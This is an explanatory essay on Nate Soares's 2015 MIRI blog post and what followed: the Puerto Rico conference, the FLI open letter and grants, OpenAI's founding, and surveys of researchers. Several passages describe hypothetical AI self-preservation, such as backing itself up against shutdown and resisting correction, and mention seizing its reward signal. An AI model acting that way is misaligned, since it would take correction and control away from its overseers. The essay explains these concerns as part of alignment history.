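# Nate Soares's "An Astounding Year" (2015): what MIRI hoped for and what followed

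## What the post said, and to whom

*An Astounding Year* is a blog post that Nate Soares published on 16 July 2015 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He had led MIRI for about six weeks. Soares told MIRI's supporters that in twelve months, smarter-than-human AI and its dangers had gone from a fringe worry to a subject that leading AI researchers and famous businessmen discussed in public. He described a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter and a $10 million grant program that Elon Musk funded, and finished by asking how fast MIRI could grow. MIRI opened its summer fundraiser the next day.

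### MIRI and the alignment problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He came to think that such systems might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on the danger instead. For years much of that work consisted of finding an audience, through a conference called the Singularity Summit and essays on rationality. The institute sold the conference and its old name at the end of 2012, became MIRI a month later and turned to mathematical research. It was still very small in 2015. The charity evaluator GiveWell put MIRI's budget at about $1 million a year in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and Soares counted three researchers.

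They worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers and users intend. The term was fairly new. MIRI had earlier used the term "Friendly AI", and Soares recalled in a June 2015 question-and-answer session that Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had suggested "alignment".

Soares (2015), writing to effective altruists (people who try to work out where their money and effort do the most good), illustrated the problem as MIRI saw it by imagining a system built to carry out whatever plan it predicts will cure cancer soonest. Such a system might, without any malice, kidnap people for experiments and make backup copies of itself in case it was switched off, since both steps serve the plan. A simpler goal would not remove the difficulty. In the June session Soares said that even with unlimited computing power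 he would not know how to write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible. He divided the work into building a system that reliably pursues any goal at all, building one that helps its makers correct what they see as its flaws, and building one that can learn human values and intentions from data. MIRI's own program, agent foundations, dealt with the underlying mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would predict, decide and trust its successors.

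Soares had come to MIRI recently. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015), he explained that he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and that the institute offered him a job soon afterwards. He posted this under his username on LessWrong, a discussion forum from which MIRI drew much of its support. In his first year or so as a research fellow, he wrote a dozen papers, half as primary author. He became executive director on 1 June 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser left for GiveWell.

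### Bostrom's book and its famous readers

Soares began his account of the year with *Superintelligence*, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published in July 2014. The word means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom left open when machines might reach the human level, but he argued that superintelligence would probably follow surprisingly quickly, because a machine that can improve its own abilities can use each improvement to make the next. Such a machine would have reasons to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. He also argued that most goals lead to results nobody wanted once somebody turns them into instructions for a machine. Bostrom concluded that people have to work out how to control a superintelligence before the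 first one exists, because afterwards it would resist correction.

Little of this was new. *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), credited him with bringing the rigor of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academic thought. Bostrom's book became a bestseller anyway, and the post names three prominent readers who helped bring it to public attention.

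On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). In a public question session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, Bill Gates said he expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He thought their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about a few decades later (The Fiscal Times, 2015). That spring he appeared with Musk in an interview with the head of the Chinese search company Baidu and said he would "highly recommend" the book, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, in *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the same interview, Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where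 releasing the energy is easy and containing it is hard.

The last of the three was Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

None of these three was an AI researcher. Khatchadourian observed in November 2015 that the people who saw no problem in AI tended to work in the field, and that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer concerns. The part of the post about researchers therefore matters more than the part about celebrities.

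### The argument, in order

Soares opens by saying that in July 2014, long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI were not part of mainstream discussion, and fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment. A year later, he writes, Musk, Gates and Altman were citing Bostrom as a guide to the questions the field should ask.

Soares writes that the turning point, "as far as I can tell", came in January 2015, when Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit, brought academics, industry researchers and the organizations that study long-term risk to San Juan. He arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together. By his account, that consensus led to an open letter and a document of research priorities that cites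 MIRI's work extensively. Musk, impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to the problem, then gave $10 million for grants.

The following paragraphs collect signs of momentum. Part of Musk's money went to Bostrom for a new research center and part to MIRI; CSER had begun hiring; Soares and Russell had spoken on a panel at a Washington think tank; and MIRI was in talks with the National Science Foundation about extending its funding to some of the letter's concerns. AAAI, the leading scientific society in AI, had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and two large conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, planned their first sessions on AI safety. (Soares calls both of them machine learning conferences, a slip, since IJCAI covers AI in general.)

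Soares then turns to his own institute, MIRI, which had hired one research fellow in March and signed two more researchers for late summer. Russell and Bart Selman, another senior AI academic, had just become advisers. The staff had written overview papers on their research agenda, helped to organize a decision theory conference at Cambridge, opened an online forum for partial results and run four of six planned summer workshops. A training program for mathematicians and computer scientists was one week old. Soares presents much of this as preparation for growth, which fits his account two weeks earlier in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. He wrote there that MIRI had decided in January to prepare for it, shortly after the conference, when the staff concluded that money for the field would become easier to find.

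This led Soares to ask, "how quickly can we grow?" MIRI could already afford one more researcher, possibly two, and still keep a year's expenses in reserve. Soares thought it could grow much faster with more money. He wrote that other groups were only starting to think about how to approach alignment, while MIRI had "a host of ideas" and needed people and funds to pursue them.

### Good news for donors

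Soares wrote for people who already gave to MIRI or might soon. He addressed "our long-time backers" directly and told them that their support had brought the effort to this point. MIRI (2015) announced the fundraiser on 17 July, with five targets from $250,000 to $6 million, and listed *An Astounding Year* among the posts explaining it.

The post's fundraising purpose is a reason to read it with care, especially for what Soares chose to include, his adjectives and who gets the credit. He is unlikely to have invented names, dates or sums, because they were easy to check and many of his readers followed the field closely. His witnesses call for care too, because Tegmark, Bostrom and Russell, three of the main figures in his account, all advised MIRI, as the institute itself stated that August in *Assessing our past and potential impact*. The extensive citations in the priorities document are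 also a little less impressive given that MIRI had rushed out its agenda papers so that people at the conference could read and cite them.

Soares quotes Bill Gates accurately but makes his remark sound more specific than it was. *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* (Quartz) reports that a Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Soares prints the full answer but introduces it as a challenge to *researchers* who are not concerned, though Gates had not mentioned researchers. The LessWrong version of the appeal, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (So8res, 2015), went further and described Gates as puzzled that so many researchers were not using Bostrom's book as a guide.

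Good news was also awkward to bring to donors, because a field with rich new backers has less need of small gifts. One reader, a trader named Maxwell Fritz, asked why MIRI was not "overflowing with money already" if the very rich were on board and experts believed in it. Soares gave an answer in MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, four days after the post. He argued that early money shapes a young field and said he would very likely take $10 million at once over $20 million in five years. So the optimism was not just salesmanship, since a writer who cared only about donations might have emphasized how neglected the field was.

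Soares expressed more doubt elsewhere that summer. In June he said his expectations for the next five years ranged from "that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars flowing into the field. He also conceded to effective altruists that the momentum might dissipate, or go entirely to short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. *An Astounding Year* mentions neither doubt, so he evidently gave his donors only the more optimistic part of what he expected.

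### Facts, causes and forecasts

Much of the post plainly reports who attended the conference, who received which grant, and whom MIRI hired. Other claims can't be checked until their terms are defined. "Fewer than five people," for example, depends on who counts as working on alignment full-time. The claim of "consensus" is even harder to check. Soares attended the conference and could describe the mood there, but within two paragraphs he generalizes from its attendees to "AI researchers," which requires evidence from beyond the conference.

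Soares's causal claims are less secure, and he hedges some of them. He treats the conference as the turning point, the consensus as the source of the letter, and the speed with which researchers changed their minds as the reason for Musk's gift. But Musk had publicly warned about AI five months before the San Juan conference, so the conference cannot explain his concern, though it may explain the timing and form of his gift. Soares also writes that much of the new momentum can "plausibly be traced back, by one path or another" to early meetings, blogs and outreach that MIRI's donors had helped to pay for. That claim is nearly impossible to test, and it is the one his readers had most reason to welcome. A month later MIRI shared the credit more widely, naming Bostrom and FHI, Tegmark and FLI, Russell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and CSER.

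Few of the post's statements are explicit forecasts. Soares expected that some people would one day look back on Puerto Rico as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment", and that 2015 would look from outside like the year AI researchers began to take the obstacles seriously. He thought MIRI would probably make a few hires out of its summer programs. Readers have to infer his larger expectations from words like "jump-starting" and "tipping point". They amount to three hopes that can be checked against later events.

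One claim is that AI researchers had come to agree that the problem was serious. Agreeing could mean signing a letter in favor of beneficial AI, believing that superintelligence might be catastrophic, or changing one's own research. In *Why Now Matters*, Soares wrote that there was still "relatively little consensus on how to approach these issues", so he meant that researchers agreed there was a problem, but not on how to solve it.

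He also hoped grant money would start a research field. For that to happen, researchers have to stay after their grants end, others have to join them, and a fair share of the research has to be work on long-term risks, which Soares feared short-term projects would crowd out.

The last hope was that MIRI itself could turn staff and funds into results. MIRI defined large-scale progress as taking important problems that nobody could yet state precisely and bringing them to the point where the answer was known in principle, even if no practical algorithm existed. When someone asked Soares in June what he hoped to achieve within five years, he named a solid theoretical understanding of how to build a safe, general AI with unlimited computing power.

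## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter: how far the agreement went

Soares's claim that AI researchers had come to agree goes back to "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI kept journalists out. Nobody could pass on a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015). Most speakers later put their talks online, but the discussions stayed private. Soares presumably had these discussions in mind when he wrote of a "rapidly-formed consensus".

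The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) gives short biographies of at least 75 participants, including the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's general counsel, several economists and Elon Musk. About a quarter worked for MIRI, FHI, FLI or CSER, or had helped to found one of them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning, are not listed. FLI could choose its guests because it did not make the conference public until it was over, as a LessWrong post from early 2015, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, pointed out.

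A meeting put together like this can show that eminent researchers were willing to take the subject seriously, but not what the rest of the field thought. Soares's surprise is still informative, since he presumably knew roughly who was coming and expected an argument anyway.

### What people signed

The open letter is better evidence because its wording is fixed and the names are public. The Future of Life Institute released it on 11 January with over 70 signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Anyone who signed the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accepted that research on making AI robust and beneficial is "both important and timely", and that researchers could already pursue concrete directions. The letter uses the phrase "broad consensus" for a milder claim, that AI research is progressing steadily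 and will probably affect society more and more.

The open letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or even "risk". The closest it comes to the alignment problem is the statement "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone would dispute. Signatories did not have to believe that human-level AI was near or that it would be dangerous, and they did not promise to change their own research.

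This helps to explain how many people signed. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed, though they had not been in San Juan. Stephen Hawking and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* reprinted it in 2015, and eventually 11,251.

The letter required so little that Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, could have signed it without contradicting himself, though he is not among the prominent signatories FLI lists. He had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the NIPS conference that December, he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, as Krakovna (2015) reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. In the same discussion he endorsed long-term safety research, saying that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it.

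### Jobs, driverless cars and self-modifying machines

The attached document was more specific. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark drafted it. The version of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, gives roughly equal space to short-term and long-term research. The short-term half covers the effect of automation on wages, legal liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the computer science of reliable systems.

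That last part divides reliability into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that a system that meets them doesn't still behave badly. Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating it, and control means making sure people can correct it once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity matters most for alignment. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the result can be bad because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container,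 it will keep dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. MIRI's influence is plain here. The verification section covers machines that rewrite themselves. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on proofs cannot straightforwardly establish that an equally powerful successor reasons soundly. The validity section covers the difficulty of writing down human values and the chance that a capable system would seize control of its own reward signal. The control section calls for work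 on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or given a new purpose.

Soares wrote that the document cites MIRI's past work "extensively". Eight of its 95 references are to work by MIRI researchers, six of them technical reports from 2014 and two of them workshop papers. All eight appear in the long-term half, where they make up about a fifth of the roughly 40 works cited. "Extensively" is fair for that half, which deals with MIRI's subject, but generous for the document as a whole. The document also mentions MIRI by name and suggests that researchers could "extend or critique" its approach, which leaves open whether the approach was right.

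"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" makes a case for starting early that doesn't require anyone to expect superhuman AI. It argues that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of it is negligible, and that a non-negligible chance justifies a modest investment, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It even quotes a 2008–09 AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and still wanted more research. This was a sensible way to get skeptics to support the work, but it means their support isn't evidence that they had stopped being skeptical.

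Some colleagues disliked even this much. In the *AI Magazine* version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a paragraph rejecting the label "anti-AI", which critics had attached to their agenda.

### What other researchers thought

Soares also cited the big AI conferences as a sign that the field was "taking notice". The AAAI workshop took place, and the priorities document cites papers from it by Tegmark, by Bill Hibbard, and by Soares and his colleagues. The NIPS event became a symposium called Algorithms Among Us, with panels on near-term effects, the time left until general AI, and research priorities. IJCAI, which met in Buenos Aires that July, is better remembered for another FLI open letter, which opposed autonomous weapons, a subject from the short-term half of the priorities document.

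The speakers at NIPS did not agree on much. Ng argued that nobody can forecast anything beyond five years, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, replied that someone so uncertain can't rule out general AI in 20 years either. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought that the press exaggerated how close the danger was, but that the research was getting too little thought and money. He recommended work on keeping an AI's goals stable, interrupting it safely and confining it, all close to MIRI's concerns. Krakovna also mentions that FLI members helped run the symposium. Its three chief organizers, including Shanahan, had all been in San Juan. The conference's guests had made real progress by taking the subject to a much larger meeting, but the symposium isn't evidence that the field was taking it up independently.

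Surveys give a better picture of the field. Katja Grace, who had attended the San Juan conference as a MIRI researcher, led AI Impacts, the project that ran the best-known ones. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 352 people, about a fifth of them, replied. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction given as an example. About half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

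The survey also presented Russell's argument that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective may push everything the objective leaves out to extremes. About 70 percent of respondents thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 percent said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 percent said it was more valuable. This is close to a direct test of Soares's claim, and it shows he was half right, since most researchers agreed there was a problem but few thought it should take priority over their other work.

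By 2023 AI researchers were more worried. That autumn AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and about 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Opinion had clearly moved in the direction Soares described, but the change took years, and by then researchers had seen powerful language models, so it would be hard to credit the San Juan conference with much of it.

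### The birthplace of a field?

Soares predicted that "some will look back" on the conference as the birthplace of AI alignment. This was a safe prediction because only a few people would have to do so for it to come true, and within weeks one LessWrong reader was already calling the meeting a "landmark."

The stronger reading, that the field began in Puerto Rico, has serious alternatives. MIRI had already worked on the problem for a decade. Russell and his co-authors presented their document as a "natural continuation" of the 2008–09 AAAI panel and similar efforts. Bostrom's book had come out six months earlier. If the field means machine learning researchers working on the safety of the systems they build, a better starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

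Two of that paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were graduate students when they went to San Juan. So were Owain Evans and Viktoriya Krakovna, who both made careers in alignment research. These junior guests, with their careers ahead of them, are probably better evidence for the birthplace story than the famous names in MIRI's photo caption. But all four were already interested enough to be invited, so the conference may have done more to introduce them to each other than to persuade them.

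### OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, later remembered 2015 very differently. In a 2023 podcast interview, published as *Full Transcript*, he recalled a conference on the risk of AI disaster that Musk had attended, and his hope that powerful people would finally act. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said, and called it close to the worst possible response. He did not name the conference, but he dated his disappointment to 2015, which fits the San Juan conference. In 2021 he had written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

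OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory, backed by Musk, Sam Altman and others with $1 billion in pledges. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails the founders exchanged beforehand. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that he would rather see somebody beat Google to it. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a board of five that included Musk, Bill Gates and himself, and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

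That was on 24 June, three weeks before Soares published *An Astounding Year*. Musk, Gates and Altman are the three famous readers of *Superintelligence* whom Soares cited to MIRI's donors as a sign of progress. Two of them had already agreed to join the race to build advanced AI, and they wanted the third on the board. Evidently, people who took Bostrom's warning seriously could still respond to it in different ways.

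Yudkowsky's claim that OpenAI came out of the conference is weaker. Musk was in San Juan, and so was Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who signed the open letter and later led OpenAI's research. But the participant list doesn't include Altman, who proposed the laboratory, or Greg Brockman, another founder. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman remembered many dinners about AI that year, especially in the summer and often with Musk. His anniversary essay, OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), doesn't mention San Juan. Musk was already alarmed about AI before the conference, and the emails show a more direct motive, fear of Google and DeepMind. The conference may have brought some of the people together, but nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI would not have existed without it.

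One of Yudkowsky's two complaints about OpenAI's launch concerned openness. He argued that any way of making a powerful AI safe would probably involve strict limits on what the system does. Anyone with a copy could remove those limits, so he thought giving the technology to everybody was the wrong remedy. However, OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than their publicity suggested. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

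The complaint about rivalry is harder to answer. Musk and DeepMind's founders were all still signatories of the open letter when OpenAI launched, eleven months after the letter's release. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make his new staff huge counteroffers and was "literally cornering people at NIPS", the same conference where Legg and Ng were discussing safety. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

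OpenAI's defenders have replied that other competitors would have appeared anyway, and that the laboratory employed serious safety researchers, including Christiano. Critics answered that those researchers could have worked at DeepMind, that several had left OpenAI by 2021, and that it is harder for two leading laboratories to slow down together than for one to slow down alone. The defenders' first point seems right, because advanced AI was too valuable for one company to keep to itself for long, but OpenAI may well have brought the competition forward by some years. The spirit of cooperation was real enough to impress Soares, but it had not produced any agreement between companies that OpenAI could have broken, and the letter's signatories had made no promises to one another.

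### Asking for more than research

Later appeals asked for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (September 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Nobody could consistently sign it while believing, as Ng did in 2015, that the subject was too remote to worry about.

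In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for means to slow AI down. In September the heads of leading laboratories also endorsed a slower pace, as Axios reported on 13 September in "AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes". In 2015 researchers and executives had agreed only that safety research should accompany progress, and had not addressed its speed. It makes sense that the employees turned to the government, since a company that slows down by itself may hand the lead to a rival. Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google in his first email to Musk.

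## The $10 million grant program and the growth of the field

Elon Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released the open letter. According to CSER (2015), whose advisers included Musk, most of the $10 million was for technical research on AI, and the rest was for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk's explanation of the gift was close to the one Soares gave. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

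The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a competition for the first $6 million. Its call for proposals, in the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gave priority to research on keeping AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than it was then. FLI also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps toward that goal. Nearly 300 researchers and teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million, and FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. It gave the total awarded as about $7 million that day, $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report*, and $6.5 million on a later page. The awards it listed add up to about $6.7 million.

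Part of that came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff read the proposals as they came in, concluded that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. They were pleased with the applications overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI had led them to expect. The $105 million is therefore a poor measure of how much good research lacked funding.

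Musk's share was also awkward to spend, because the panel had to spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. The panel was choosing all the projects at once, so giving $100,000 to a one-year project would leave $100,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money covered shorter projects, and its staff helped stretch other budgets over a longer period.

FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this deterred some strong applicants at leading institutions and was one reason few of the winners worked on deep learning. That was a serious gap, because deep learning produced most of the AI progress of the next decade.

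### What the winners did with the money

The largest grant for a single research project, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley. His group started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out which goal would explain the behavior. At the NIPS conference in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues presented cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which turns this into a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore does better by learning what the person wants than by acting on a guess, and the person has a reason to teach it, even if that means behaving differently than they would alone.

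Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness of the same method. Most such algorithms assume that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If a student procrastinated on an essay, an algorithm with this assumption might infer that the student did not want to finish it. Evans and his co-authors built models of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, so that a machine could infer what such people want despite their mistakes. They also wrote an online textbook on the approach.

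Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, received $200,000 to work on a more immediate problem. An AI system can make confident mistakes when it is given input unlike its training data. Dietterich's team at Oregon State University studied how a system could detect such cases, behave cautiously and ask a person for help. One of their papers analyzed how many examples an algorithm needs to detect rare anomalies reliably. In his presidential address to AAAI in February 2016, Dietterich also talked about making AI robust, and the speech reached a far larger audience than any of the papers.

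Katja Grace's AI Impacts project got a small grant of $49,310. Together with $8,700 from FHI, this was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, as Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts*. But during that period Grace and her colleagues ran their first survey of machine learning researchers, which people still cite.

Soares had feared that short-term projects would take the money. Judging by the project summaries, about half of it went to work mainly concerned with human-level or more capable AI, or about a third if Nick Bostrom's strategy center is excluded. The rest paid for research on subjects such as trading algorithms, the legal liability of robots and autonomous weapons.

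### Bostrom's center

Bostrom's award of $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, was for a joint Oxford–Cambridge center that would develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before anyone built AI more capable than people. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom said the grant would help form the world's largest group working to make sure AI benefits everyone.

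The center held a workshop on controlling advanced AI and another on policy, where participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda. Bostrom also published a report on openness in AI development in 2016, soon after OpenAI's launch drew attention to the subject. He argued that sharing research freely could make the race to build advanced AI closer and tempt competitors to take more risks.

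FHI closed in April 2024. According to its farewell statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds since 2020. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had built up a program on AI governance at FHI, and FLI gave that program $276,000 in 2018. The program left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that it had about 40 staff in 2025. The Centre is probably the most substantial result of Bostrom's plan for a strategy center, though Musk's money paid for only part of it.

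### The rest of the $10 million

FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It opened a second round of grants in December 2017. In July 2018 it gave ten projects a total of $2 million, all of it from Musk's original pledge (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The two rounds used at most $8 million of his money. FLI's reports on them do not explain what happened to the other $2 million or more.

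This time FLI would only fund research relevant to general AI, meaning systems that can match or outperform people at all intellectual tasks. FLI explained in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that the field had "expanded considerably" since the first round, but many of the newcomers were working on immediate or fairly short-term issues. Soares had raised a similar worry in 2015. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 181 teams that asked for $47 million, well down from the first round, probably in large part because the subject was narrower.

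FLI no longer depends on Musk. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a major gift in 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. In 2025, FLI gave $26.7 million to other charities, about four times the whole 2015 round. It now refuses money from companies trying to build general AI, and names Musk's company, SpaceXAI, as one of them.

### Open Philanthropy looks back

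The most detailed assessment of the 2015 grants is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, written a year and a half after the projects began. It is candid but not independent. Many of its judgments come from Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

The review repeats FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. The count of peer-reviewed papers is too high, because FLI's list of publications from the program has 43 entries and at least five of them are technical reports, working papers or preprints. One is dated 2013, two years before the grants.

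Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Six projects on policy and strategy impressed the reviewers less. Another eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway, and two supported training in reasoning skills. If these groups don't overlap, the reviewers did not characterize the remaining eight projects. The reviewers warned that they had not studied the projects in depth.

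Open Philanthropy tried to work out what its $1,186,000 had achieved. About eight of the winning projects had been below the cutoff before it added the money, and six of those were going fairly well after a year. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, had sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals. Ten of them reached the second round and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would not have won without him.

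The low cost of many projects surprised the reviewers. A number of three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost. One possible explanation is FLI's advice to keep proposals under $100,000. Another is that some of the money topped up research that already had other support, which fits the reviewers' main and growing worry that researchers might relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

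Stefano Ermon's grant at Stanford shows how hard it is to tell whether FLI's money led to new work. He received $250,000 to make automated reasoning more reliable, and his group's papers from the grant cover subjects like hash functions and model counting. These bear on reliability, but the group might have written them without FLI. In 2018 Ermon won a second grant, for research on value alignment, so the first may have drawn him closer to the subject. By then FLI evidently shared the reviewers' concern, because it warned second-round applicants that it would not fund existing programs recast to fit the theme.

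Open Philanthropy's main aim had been to help the field grow, but the reviewers could not say how much the grants had done. They believed that the competition had led researchers in neighboring areas to think about safety and had made the subject more respectable. However, they had no measure of either change, and a year and a half was too short to see whether people would stay. Bostrom's book, the open letter and the founding of OpenAI had also all come within 18 months of one another, which made it hard to separate out the effect of the grants. Since FLI would have held the competition anyway, the reviewers concluded that Open Philanthropy's contribution had probably made little difference to the field's growth.

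The review does not compare the winners with the 260 or so unsuccessful applicants. Such a comparison, especially with those who had only just missed out, would have come closer to showing whether the grants made a difference. If the winners were still working on safety five years later and the near-winners were not, the money would have been a likely reason.

### The National Science Foundation

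Soares had told donors about MIRI's talks with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the academic computer science in the United States. Government support could continue for decades, so it would have mattered more in the long run than a single gift.

Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at the NSF, contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's call for proposals in an NSF notice on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The notice was a "Dear Colleague Letter", which the agency uses to invite proposals on a topic, typically within an existing program. The reviewers concluded from this that they had underestimated the influence of academics like Russell on government funders.

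The NSF did not open a dedicated program until 2023, when it started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy, a private funder that had been involved since 2015, was a partner and provided part of the money. Soares's remark about talks was accurate, but the program came eight years later, after ChatGPT had made AI safety a subject of ordinary politics.

### Counting the researchers

Soares's figure for July 2014 was "fewer than five" full-time researchers. McAleese estimates that by 2025 about 600 people were doing technical research on AI safety and another 500 were working on policy, advocacy and related matters. He counts full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. By his account, the technical field grew slowly until about 2020 and rapidly after that.

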